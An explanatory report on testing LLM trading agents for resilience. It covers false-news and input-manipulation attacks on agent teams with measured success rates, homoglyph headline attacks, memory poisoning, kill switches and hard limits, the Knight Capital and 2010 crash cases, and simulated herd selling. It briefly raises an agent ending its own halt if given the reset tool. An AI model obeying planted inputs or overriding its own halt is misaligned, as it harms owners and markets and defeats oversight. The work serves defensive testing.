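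Na and colleagues also let three analysts vote, but one faulty source could still change the decision. With GPT-4.1, false articles sent to the news analyst succeeded 0.7% of the time when they aimed for a sale and 44.2% when they aimed for a purchase. On almost 45% of the days counted, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so one wrong vote was enough for a majority. When the researchers attacked two analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

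Healthy analysts often disagree, so three of them don't work like three copies of a data feed, which agree when healthy. A tester should include days when the vote is close in the clean run, because a single fault has the most influence on those days.

Na and colleagues repeated some tests three times with the models' randomness set to zero. The success rates still differed by 4.2 percentage points on average between repetitions, so a gap of a few points between two designs is weak evidence that one is better.

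Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, varied the share of false social-media posts that a system read while trading Apple shares in November 2021. They averaged five runs per setting. The table shows how much consistently negative posts changed the month's return, in percentage points.

| Share of posts that were false | Team with three analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
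| 15% | −0.6 | −5.2 |
| 30% | −3.2 | −5.6 |
| 45% | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| 60% | −4.3 | −6.2 |
| 75% | −4.4 | −5.4 |

In the team, only one analyst read the posts, and the other two used company accounts and news. That helped most when few posts were false. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did not measurably reduce the team's return, even when they made up 75% of posts, so the system would have passed a test that used them. This resembles the results for price predictors, where random errors largely cancelled out and errors in a chosen direction added up.

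These results cover only one stock in one month. GPT-4o-mini, the model in this test, came out in 2024, so its training data may have included what happened to Apple shares in 2021. That could affect both the clean runs and the fault runs.

Two studies, one by Na and colleagues and one by Sua and colleagues, found that teams of agents usually resist false inputs better than a single agent. Wang and Saxena found that extra agents helped only when they reported to a central agent. False news succeeded 9% of the time against that design and 74% of the time against a team of equals that debated. Na and colleagues, by contrast, often found the central-agent design to be the weakest. When they reversed the market analyst's goal to push a GPT-4.1 team towards selling, the attack succeeded 55.7% of the time with a central agent and 0.3% of the time with a vote. The studies used different models,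 instructions and faults, so a firm can't rely on a general ranking of designs and has to test its own team of agents.

### From false inputs to missing ones

None of these experiments cuts off an agent's price feed or blocks its orders. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) comes closest to testing missing data. It replaces letters in a company's name in headlines with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. A person can't see the change, but the software can no longer match the headline to a stock, so it misses the news item without giving an error message.

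The system traded ten large US stocks for 14 months, starting with $1 million and paying trading costs. A language model matched each headline to a company and scored it as positive or negative. A fixed rule then combined an average of these scores with a neural network's price forecast to determine the trades. The results therefore show how lost news affects a rule-based decision, not how a language-model agent would reason about missing news.

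Each fault run altered the headlines about one company on one day. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, failed to match 99% of the altered headlines. The system returned 19.2% over the 14 months in the clean run and an average of 3.67 percentage points less in the fault runs. Results in the fault runs ranged from 17.7 points below the clean run to 4.6 points above it.

These effects seem too large for a single day of lost news. Without any news, the system returned 7.9%, so the headlines about all ten companies added about 11.3 percentage points. Losing one company's headlines for one day apparently removed a third of that benefit. A likely explanation is that one changed trade alters the cash available for later trades, and the runs drift further apart over the following months. The worst and best results came from changes on consecutive days near the start, 28 and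 29 February 2024.

If the clean run was also lucky in its trades, almost any disturbance would lower the average return. The tester could check this by making harmless changes, such as starting with $999,000 instead of $1 million, and measuring how much the final return varies. Only a drop larger than that variation would count as an effect of the missing headlines. The same check would be useful for Rizvani and colleagues' other test, in which adding hidden negative words to headlines lowered the return by an average of 3.18 points.

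The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still matched 88% of headlines containing altered letters to a company, and the return of the trading system that used it changed by only 0.5 points on average. A simple filter that converts the Cyrillic letters back also stopped the attack in every test and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Garbled characters can also occur by accident, so testers should include them. They should also count the headlines that match no company, because a sudden rise would reveal that the system is losing news without reporting an error.

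The TradeTrap results are more relevant to a venue outage. If a venue executes an agent's orders but its confirmations don't arrive, the agent receives the same wrong input as when Yan and colleagues set its recorded holdings to zero, and is likely to place the same orders. It may buy the same shares at every decision until the record is corrected or its cash runs out.

An agent can read a clear error message and decide to wait, so tests with convincing false data are little help in predicting how it would respond to one. An agent that rejects a fake headline may still handle an error badly by repeating an order.

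Partial answers deserve particular attention. Suppose an agent owns Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia shares and asks its broker's tool for a list of positions.

| Fault in the tool's answer | Mistake to look for | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer before the time limit | The agent uses the last list it received | Send no new orders until the positions are known |
| An error message | The agent treats the account as empty | Retry a few times, then alert a person |
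| A list without Nvidia | The agent buys Nvidia again | Compare the list with past trades and stop if a position is missing |
| A complete list from yesterday | The agent repeats today's trades | Reject the list because of its age |

An incomplete list of positions is probably the hardest fault to recognise, because every entry in it is correct. Ordinary software can catch it if the tool is also required to return the number of positions. If the number is three and the list has two entries, the software rejects the answer before the model reads it.

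The tester should keep each fault in place for at least 20 decisions, which is long enough to show whether the agent notices that its purchases never appear in its holdings. If the holdings read zero only once, the agent might make a single unnecessary purchase that looks like a normal trade.

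## Limits and kill switches outside the model

When a faulty record makes an agent keep buying, hard limits and other controls outside the model have to stop it. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) describes most of the usual controls and recommends them for AI systems too. But these controls also depend on data and connections, so the fault that misleads the agent can disable them too.

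### How the controls work

The numbers in the table are examples.

| Control | What it reads | When it acts | What it does | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-size limit | Number of shares in the order | The order exceeds 1,000 shares, or nobody has set a limit for that share | Rejects the order | The next order within the limit passes |
| Price limit | The order's price and a reference price | The two differ by more than 5% | Rejects the order | The next order within the limit passes |
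| Position limit | Holdings, open orders and unknown orders | The position could exceed 2,000 shares | Rejects the order | The position shrinks or open orders end |
| Loss limit | Cash, holdings and current prices | The day's loss reaches $3,000 | Blocks orders that add risk | A person resets it |
| Fast path | Price changes and the age of the data | The price drops sharply or the data stop | Freezes new orders and cancels open ones | Automatically, once the market is calm and the data are current |
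| Kill switch | A person's command, or a serious breach of a limit | Immediately | Blocks all new orders and cancels all open ones | An authorised person resets it |

An order-size limit of 1,000 shares does not stop an agent from sending the same 100-share order 500 times. FIA therefore also recommends a cap on repeated executions that switches the strategy off until an authorised person turns it back on. An execution counter stays at zero if the venue's confirmations do not arrive, so the firm should also count the orders it sends.

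A price limit is unreliable if its reference price is wrong, and a market order has no price to compare with the reference. FIA recommends blocking orders while the data look stale, based on the time since the last update, the gap between the best bid and ask, or the price's distance from an average.

As in the earlier futures example, a position limit has to count unknown orders as well as open ones:

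largest possible position = shares held + open buy orders + unknown buy orders

If the limit takes the number of shares held from the agent's own faulty file, it starts again from zero at every decision. It needs a separate count that adds every order it lets through and subtracts an order only when the venue or broker confirms that the order has ended without a trade.

A loss limit also needs a current price:

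loss = value at the start of the day − (cash + shares × latest price)

If the agent buys 1,000 shares at $100 and the feed then freezes at $99.50, the calculated loss stays at $500. If the share price falls to $95, the real loss is $5,000, but the $3,000 limit still lets the agent buy more. A false price can also trigger the limit when there is no such loss. At Berkshire's false price of $185 in June 2024, the owner of one share would have appeared to lose more than $620,000. A loss limit should therefore also block orders when its price is too old, and get its prices from the broker instead of the agent's feed. The position limit is a useful backstop because it does not depend on prices.

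A fast path has to wait for the model if it runs inside a program that does nothing else until the model answers. The model's answer can also arrive after the freeze, with an order based on market data from before the freeze. The gateway should discard any decision that began before the freeze, even if the answer arrives after trading has resumed.

Each cancellation is also a message, so a system with 2,000 open orders and a cap of 100 messages a second needs 20 seconds to cancel them one by one. FIA recommends that such caps never reject a cancellation.

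The kill switch can always block new orders, because it does so in the firm's own gateway, but it can't cancel open orders at a venue it can't reach. FIA recommends that exchanges provide a separate channel for cancellations, but a major network failure at the firm may cut off that channel too. Cancel-on-disconnect, which runs at the exchange, is then the only automatic way to remove the orders. Customers who trade through a broker have less protection. If their connection to the broker drops, the broker's system typically can't pass a cancellation to the exchange, so they have to contact the broker.

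FIA calls the kill switch a last resort and suggests that it may be redundant if the other limits are adequate, but those limits can make it redundant only while they have correct data.

### Combining a control with a fault

Testing each control on a normal day would miss most of these problems. The tester should trigger the control and the fault together.

| Control | Simultaneous fault | To pass |
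|---|---|---|
| Price limit | The order book freezes for both the agent and the check | The check blocks orders because its reference price is old |
| Position limit | The venue executes orders but sends no confirmations | The true position never exceeds the limit |
| Loss limit | The feed freezes and the true price then falls 5% | The limit acts on the age of the price |
| Fast path | The price drops while the model is making a decision | The gateway discards the late order |
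| Kill switch | The agent's computer freezes | A person can operate the switch from another machine |
| Kill switch | The venue is unreachable | The system blocks new orders and shows the cancellations as unconfirmed |

For the last test, suppose the agent has an open order to buy 1,000 shares when its connection to the venue fails at 10:00:00. A person triggers the kill switch five seconds later. The venue is still running but has no cancel-on-disconnect, so the order stays open, and at 10:00:10 another trader sells the agent 1,000 shares. A badly designed switch clears the firm's own list of orders and displays "0 open orders". The person believes the agent owns nothing, although it has $100,000 of unhedged shares.

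When the connection returns, the system should send the stored cancellation, detect the purchase and alert the person. Some kill switches still allow orders that reduce risk, which would let the system hedge the shares, but a switch can identify such orders only if its record of holdings is correct.

### False halts and late halts

A sensitive fast path stops trading for no good reason, while an insensitive one acts too late or not at all. With 30% annual volatility, the $100 example share typically moves 9.6 cents in a minute. Suppose the fast path checks the price once a minute and freezes trading after a fall of more than *k* times that amount. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the expected number of false halts in a 390-minute trading day is:

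false halts per day = 390 × P(fall larger than k standard deviations)

The last column of the table shows the chance that the fast path stops the agent during a real price fall of 25 cents a minute for ten minutes, plus the usual random movement.

| k | Fall that stops trading | False halts | Chance of a halt during the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 cents | 9 per day | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 29 cents | 1 every 2 days | 99% |
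| 4 | 38 cents | 1 every 4 months | 58% |
| 5 | 48 cents | 1 every 35 years | 8% |

The choice of threshold matters mainly for slow declines. When the price crashes 9% in five minutes, it falls by about $1.80 a minute, and all four thresholds stop the agent at the first check.

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a false halt costs $50 in missed trades, a missed slide costs $5,000, and two slides happen each year. The expected cost is then about $6,800 a year at *k* = 3, $4,400 at *k* = 4 and $9,200 at *k* = 5. If a false halt costs only $20, *k* = 3 becomes the cheapest.

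Real prices make large moves far more often than a normal distribution predicts, and the agents may cause some of those moves. In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena counted how many times an hour a fast path stopped 400 agents when there was no shock. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced these false halts from 0.6 to 0.2 an hour for agents based on the language model DeepSeek-v4-flash, and from 2.4 to 1.5 for agents based on Gemini-3.5-flash. Under a normal distribution, they would have fallen by a factor of almost 5,000. They fell much less because the agents' own trades moved the price, so an owner should count false halts in a closed-loop test before relying on the normal distribution.

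Volatility also changes during the day. If prices move twice as much as usual after the opening, a threshold set at three standard deviations is equivalent to only 1.5, and about one minute in 15 triggers a halt. The restart needs a stricter condition than the halt, or trading may switch on and off every minute. For example, the fast path could wait for five consecutive minutes without a fall of more than 15 cents.

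### Choosing a safe action

Suppose the agent holds 1,000 unhedged shares and has an open order to buy 500 more at $99.50. The fast path triggers at $99.70. The table compares what happens if the share price really falls to $95 with what happens if the apparent fall is a data error.

| Action | What it requires | Further loss if the share falls to $95 | Cost if the fall was an error |
|---|---|---|---|
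| Stop sending orders | The firm's own gateway | $6,950, because the open order executes | Missed trades |
| Stop and cancel the open order | A connection to the share venue | $4,700 | Missed trades |
| Stop, cancel and sell ten futures | Correct holdings and an open futures venue | Close to zero | Opening and closing the hedge |
| Stop, cancel and sell the shares | Correct holdings, an open share venue and enough buyers | Close to zero | Selling the shares and buying them back |

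Hedging and selling work best in this table, but they depend on what a fault is most likely to break. Selling the shares and buying them back costs about $20 when the gap between the best buying and selling prices is two cents. It costs about $1,460 when the gap is 1.46%, the average during the European outages described earlier.

Automatic selling can also spread from one agent to the next. Wang and Saxena recommend that a loss limit halt the agent instead of selling its position, because in their simulation each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

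A sensible default is to stop trading and cancel open orders immediately, hedge by a fixed rule once the holdings are confirmed, and leave selling to a person. Selling then depends on someone being available, so an agent that trades overnight needs either a person on call or positions small enough to leave unhedged until morning.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router at the US broker Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different venues, using fixed rules and no AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

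In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg, so the same instruction worked correctly on seven servers but started the old function on the eighth.

Power Peg had originally counted executed shares and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the router's code in 2005 and did not retest the function. A separate part of Knight's software detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the information never reached the router, which had the same effect as losing every confirmation from the venue.

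The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, resulting in more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

An enforced position limit would have helped Knight. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in about a second. An order-size limit would probably not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies after losses, but the router had no such control.

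The other safeguards failed too. Knight's price limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. Staff watched positions on a screen that didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Before the opening, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts.

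Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. While the router kept trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there as well. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A drill could have given staff a simple rule, such as disconnecting first and looking for the cause later.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The same check suits a language-model agent. If the agent decides to buy 1,000 shares, software outside the model can block any order that would take the total for that decision above 1,000, however often the agent calls its order tool.

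Knight had already lost almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise after the market opened on Monday. The firm fixed the system involved but didn't check more widely for missing controls. Every drill should therefore end with a check that all test data and settings are gone.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

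### Missing controls in published AI designs

In FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs for language-model trading agents, partly on how fast they react to a shock and how they limit losses. None received full credit for either. Twelve received no credit for fast reaction, and nine received none for limiting losses. No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. In TradingAgents, for example, the risk managers can override a trade, but only after a debate.

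Seven of the designs have published code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss, position limit or drawdown limit outside the model. Some papers describe controls that the code lacks or never uses. QuantAgent's code omits the risk agent and stop-loss described in its paper. FinMem's cautious mode is inactive, and FinAgent's code includes a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never runs that strategy.

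These ratings are based only on the text of the papers, so a low rating doesn't prove that a running system lacks the control. The missing limits are also less surprising because none of the seven releases includes a way to send orders to a broker. They produce decisions or run backtests. Connecting such a program to a brokerage account is dangerous if the user assumes that the "risk manager" described in the paper will enforce a limit.

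The code review relied partly on Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model that had access to the ratings of the papers and may have followed them too closely. Its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. An automatic search that didn't use the model also found no code for sending orders.

An owner can test whether limits are enforced outside the language model by replacing the model with a few lines of code that always order a million shares and connecting the system to a simulated broker. If an oversized order reaches the broker, the limit was only an instruction to the model.

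### Restarting after a halt

A short freeze by the fast path can end automatically, but a kill switch should stay on until an authorised person resets it. FIA recommends that a trader not be able to override a kill switch that the broker has activated. An agent's tools should not include the reset command either, or the agent could end its own halt.

Before the restart, the system has to reconcile its orders, holdings and cash with the venue and the broker, as it would after an outage. It also rebuilds the order book and checks its reference prices against a second source.

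A language-model agent may also have stored false data in its memory. Suppose it saw Microsoft shares fall by 60% and recover the next day, as in the TradeTrap test. It may have saved the lesson that such falls are a good time to buy, and correcting the price doesn't remove that lesson. Restoring a backup from before the fault does remove it, but also erases the agent's record of real trades made since then. The owner should therefore restore the lessons from the backup and take the current holdings from the broker's records.

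Wang and Saxena recommend saving a copy of the agent's memory after a crash, replaying the day with clean data to find the corrupted signals, and quarantining doubtful entries until someone has checked them. They also advise against basing a lasting rule on a single event.

The false entries can be hard to find. Four of the seven code releases save memory without checking its content. In TradingAgents, the model can write text that imitates the marker between log entries, which can create a record of a decision that never happened. The software that stores the memory should therefore record each entry's time and source itself, so that the owner can find everything saved since the fault began.

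The tester can check the clean-up by giving the same clean data to the restored agent and to a copy that was never exposed to the fault. If their decisions differ more than those of two healthy copies, the restored agent probably still holds some false data. Even after a successful check, it makes sense to restart with a small position limit. With a limit of 100 shares, mistakenly buying a $100 stock that then falls 5% loses at most $500.

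## When many agents react to the same fault

An agent that cancels its orders when its data fails usually protects its owner. But if many agents lose the same data and all cancel at once, anyone who still has to sell will find few buyers.

Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares of the example stock, one at $99.99, the next at $99.98 and so on down to $99.90. An investor who sells 3,000 shares gets an average of $99.98 a share. If one firm loses its feed and cancels its bid, the investor gets at most a cent less per share. But if nine of the firms use the same feed and it fails, all nine cancel. The tenth buys 1,000 shares, and the other 2,000 go to whoever bids next, perhaps at $95. Each of the nine firms would have passed its own resilience test, because cancelling open orders is the right response to a dead feed.

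Selling can do similar damage. One agent that sells 1,000 shares after a 3% fall barely moves the price, but a hundred agents with the same rule sell 100,000 shares and may cause the next 3% fall. Even a closed-loop test misses both problems if it contains only one copy of the agent.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Staff of the two US market regulators reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC staff, 2010). At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

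A limit like that normally keeps a large seller from swamping the market. This time, fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm reacted to the higher volume by selling faster, although few of the new buyers wanted to keep what they bought. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the bids in its order book shrank to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. CME then paused trading for five seconds, and the price stabilised and began to recover.

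By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell these shares had systems that paused automatically after large price moves. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors and whether exchanges would later cancel trades, which could leave a firm with only one side of a hedged position. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number left the market completely.

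Sell orders, including many private investors' stop-losses, kept arriving in order books with almost no bids. Some executed at a cent because market makers that had to quote prices at all times had posted placeholder bids that low. Between 2:40 and 3 pm, more than 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price, and exchanges cancelled them after the close. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, so the extreme prices were concentrated in securities whose buyers had disappeared.

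The firms that paused did roughly what an agent should do to score well in a single-agent resilience test, since such a fast fall in prices looks like bad data. CFTC and SEC staff conclude that one firm's withdrawal may have little effect on the market, but many firms withdrawing at once can cause a liquidity crisis. The staff do not consider delayed data the main cause of the fall, but they found that uncertainty about data influenced firms' decisions.

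The SEC found that during several busy periods in the first half of 2010, the New York Stock Exchange sent quotes to customers of one of its own feeds between a few milliseconds and several seconds before it sent them to the consolidated feed. Any firms comparing the two feeds to catch errors would have seen the same disagreement when trading was busiest. A cautious rule could then have made them all pause, although both feeds carried genuine prices.

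### How similarly language models trade

The firms of 2010 at least used different systems with different thresholds, but language-model agents often run on one of a few models and read the same news. The survey *Agentic Trading* calls simultaneous exits by such agents "mechanistically plausible", which is an inference from how they work, not a measurement.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the similarity directly. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they estimated how its trades depended on the gap and looked at what was left over. If these leftovers are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large group of agents. If their average correlation is *ρ*, part of them never cancels:

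variance of the group's average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here *σ²* is the variance for one agent and *N* is the number of agents. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With 100 agents, this correlation gives the average a variance of 0.0101, almost 50 times the 0.0002 it would have if the agents were independent. However many agents are added, averaging reduces the variance only about as much as it would with two independent agents.

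Pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests were more correlated, and sharing a developer had no clear effect. The link to ability is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs all come from seven models. Weaker models may also give noisier answers, which would lower their measured correlation even if they share the same tendencies. Some of the similarity may be reasonable, since any competent trader might react to a trend or an analyst's view.

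Wang and Saxena cite another measurement that points to little diversity. In a prediction market, ten forecasting models contributed about as much as 1.4 independent ones.

### Three models and five false reports

Agents that make similar decisions cause a crash only if their trades are large and fast enough to overwhelm the other traders. In FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade a single position, then put hundreds of agents that decide the same way into a simulated market. The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini).

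Each model saw 108 market snapshots three times. A snapshot showed a holding of 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and the prices of the last five minutes. The price change over those minutes ranged from −6% to +6%. The agent either had just bought the shares or was already losing 3% on them. Half of the snapshots also contained an unsourced report that the US markets regulator was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold.

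With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, almost always the whole position. Without it, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Headlines about a resigning chief executive or a lower profit forecast also made DeepSeek and Luna sell in most cases. A longer prompt that imitated a team of agents, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urged caution, had the same effect. A cautious risk manager offers little protection in this setup, because selling seems to be the cautious choice.

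Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real prices. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False report from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
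| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, and its stated reason was nearly always that the news needed confirmation. It was less cautious with the press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000.

The Associated Press test also showed that a model's memory of a real event can distort the results. The original tweet named Barack Obama, and with his name included, Gemini sold only 28% of the time. Most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time. Testers should therefore invent new hoaxes or change the details of old ones, because an agent may pass a famous example only because it has memorised it.

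### One simulated hour

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock, in one-second steps. The stock is always worth $100, so any lower price is a measurable error. The agents trade alongside value traders, who know the true value. When the price is below $100, the value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of the difference. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004 in calm conditions and by up to five times as much when prices are volatile.

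A steady seller pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Wang and Saxena used two shocks of this kind. In the first, a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. In the second, which imitates the 2010 crash, a program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%. The third shock, the fake headline, lowered the price by only 0.1% in a market without agents.

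Each agent owns 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needed in the earlier measurement. The agents do not all decide at the same moment. Each buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured for its model, and an agent that sells always sells its whole position. The researchers ran every setting 50 times and called a fall of at least 5% a flash crash.

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline led to a flash crash in one of the 50 runs (2%). The share rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used. In a run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents were deciding, then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. In such runs, the agents sold 63% of their owners' shares at least 5% below value. On average, the owners ended up with 5.2%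 less than if they had done nothing.

Those 400 agents own 120,000 shares, as many as the slower selling program sells. They push the price down further because nearly all of their orders arrive within four minutes instead of ten. At that pace the formula gives a fall of almost 6%, but the simulated fall averaged 9.6%. The difference probably comes from agents selling in blocks of 300 shares and from the larger price impact in a volatile market.

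A flash crash can happen without an attacker if the model sells when prices fall. The slower selling program's 2.6% fall became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. DeepSeek agents also deepened the crash modelled on 2010, from 9.2% without agents to 13.8% with 200, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. Luna agents made neither fall worse, because Luna doesn't trade on price changes alone. Gemini agents did less harm than DeepSeek agents because they bought some shares as prices fell.

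Deciding more often made the crash worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell 35.9% instead of 9.2%. More of them could sell before the price recovered, and their sales reached the value traders in a shorter time. Selling earlier would probably have been better for one agent acting alone.

### Which controls stopped the crashes

Wang and Saxena then gave the agents the controls described in the previous section. The fast path freezes orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A third control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

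| Controls | Fake headline | Slower selling program | Crash modelled on 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| US exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

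The fast path alone removed nearly all of the agents' effect. Hard limits reacted too late to some headlines, because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of the headline runs still crashed. The second-source check stopped the fake headline but did nothing about falling prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline still caused a crash in at least 80% of runs. The four old hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking only the source's name would probably have let them all through.

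A stop-loss that sells the position did far more harm than one that halts the agent. When stop-losses sold at a 3% loss, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, as each wave of sales triggered the next. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the price would fall by $48 even at the calm-market price impact (120,000 × $0.0004).

Luna agents probably faced the slower selling program in the 50 shocks that did not end this way, since that program's 2.6% fall never reaches the limit. The fast path did not help, because these stop-losses ran at the broker and bypassed it. In the crash modelled on 2010, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the fast path on. Real investors set their stop-losses at different levels, which should slow such a cascade, but stop-loss orders also contributed to the price falls of 2010.

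The US exchanges' limit up-limit down pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The price limits moved with the five-minute average price, as they did when Berkshire's shares climbed after the reopening in June 2024. For example, if a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so trading continues.

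The simulated rule seems to lack the real rule's 1% threshold for updating the reference price. In this example, the real reference price could still be near $97.70, which would put the limit at about $92.80 and stop the fall. But the simulated market is about as deep as a thinly traded stock's, and many such stocks have 10% limits. The result is good evidence that the pause can miss a fall spread over several minutes, though the real rule would probably not miss all 300.

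Halting the agents also helped their owners when the bad news was true. Wang and Saxena lowered the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind owners who held their shares. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. However, the value fell only once in this test. If it kept falling for days, an owner whose agent had stopped at a 3% loss would need to decide whether to sell.

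### How far the results apply

FARSIGHT is a preprint, and its market trades a single share whose depth the researchers chose. They varied many of their modelling choices. The table shows how often the headline caused a crash with 200 and 400 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, and how deep the crash modelled on 2010 became with 400. Most rows use 30 runs, so the starting figure is 93% rather than 92%.

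| Change to the simulation | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Depth of the 2010-style crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Price impact doesn't rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
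| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Each agent decides every 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Several plausible changes prevent the crash with 200 agents, as does having each agent split its sale into four orders. The crash with 400 agents still occurs under nearly every change except giving agents different decision cycles, which spreads their orders over ten minutes. With 600 agents on different cycles, the crash returns in 97% of runs. Real agents keep different schedules, so the 13% crash rate may be closer to reality than 100%. But some agents start a new decision as soon as news arrives, which would bunch their orders more closely than in any of these runs.

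Variety among agents can also introduce a new weakness. The 400 Luna agents had ignored falling prices when they all used a single prompt, but when they were split into the five types of investor, one of which follows trends, they turned the slower selling program into a flash crash in every run.

The effect of many agents reacting together depends on the size of their positions as well as their number. Two hundred agents with 300 shares each own $6 million of one stock. Wang and Saxena calculate that in a market five times as deep, a crash takes 1,500 agents, or about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood's customers have opened for agents. Those agents would need to follow the same model and together hold $45 million of the same stock. If each held $1,000 of it instead of $30,000, a crash would take about 45,000 agents, nearly a third of those accounts.

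The simulated agents' decisions come from only nine stored answers for each market situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the slower selling program into a crash varied from 0% to 100%. The depth of the crash modelled on 2010, with 400 DeepSeek agents, varied only from 15.8% to 18.1%. The researchers also checked the results for the headline scenario by having Luna make each agent's decisions live during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as often as with the stored answers.

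The largest gap for resilience testing is that the simulation included only shocks from news or selling. No agent lost its feed or its venue, and the value traders never stopped buying, whereas in the 2010 flash crash, buyers left the market. Freezing the agents is safe in the simulation because other traders supply the bids, but it could do harm if the agents were market makers.

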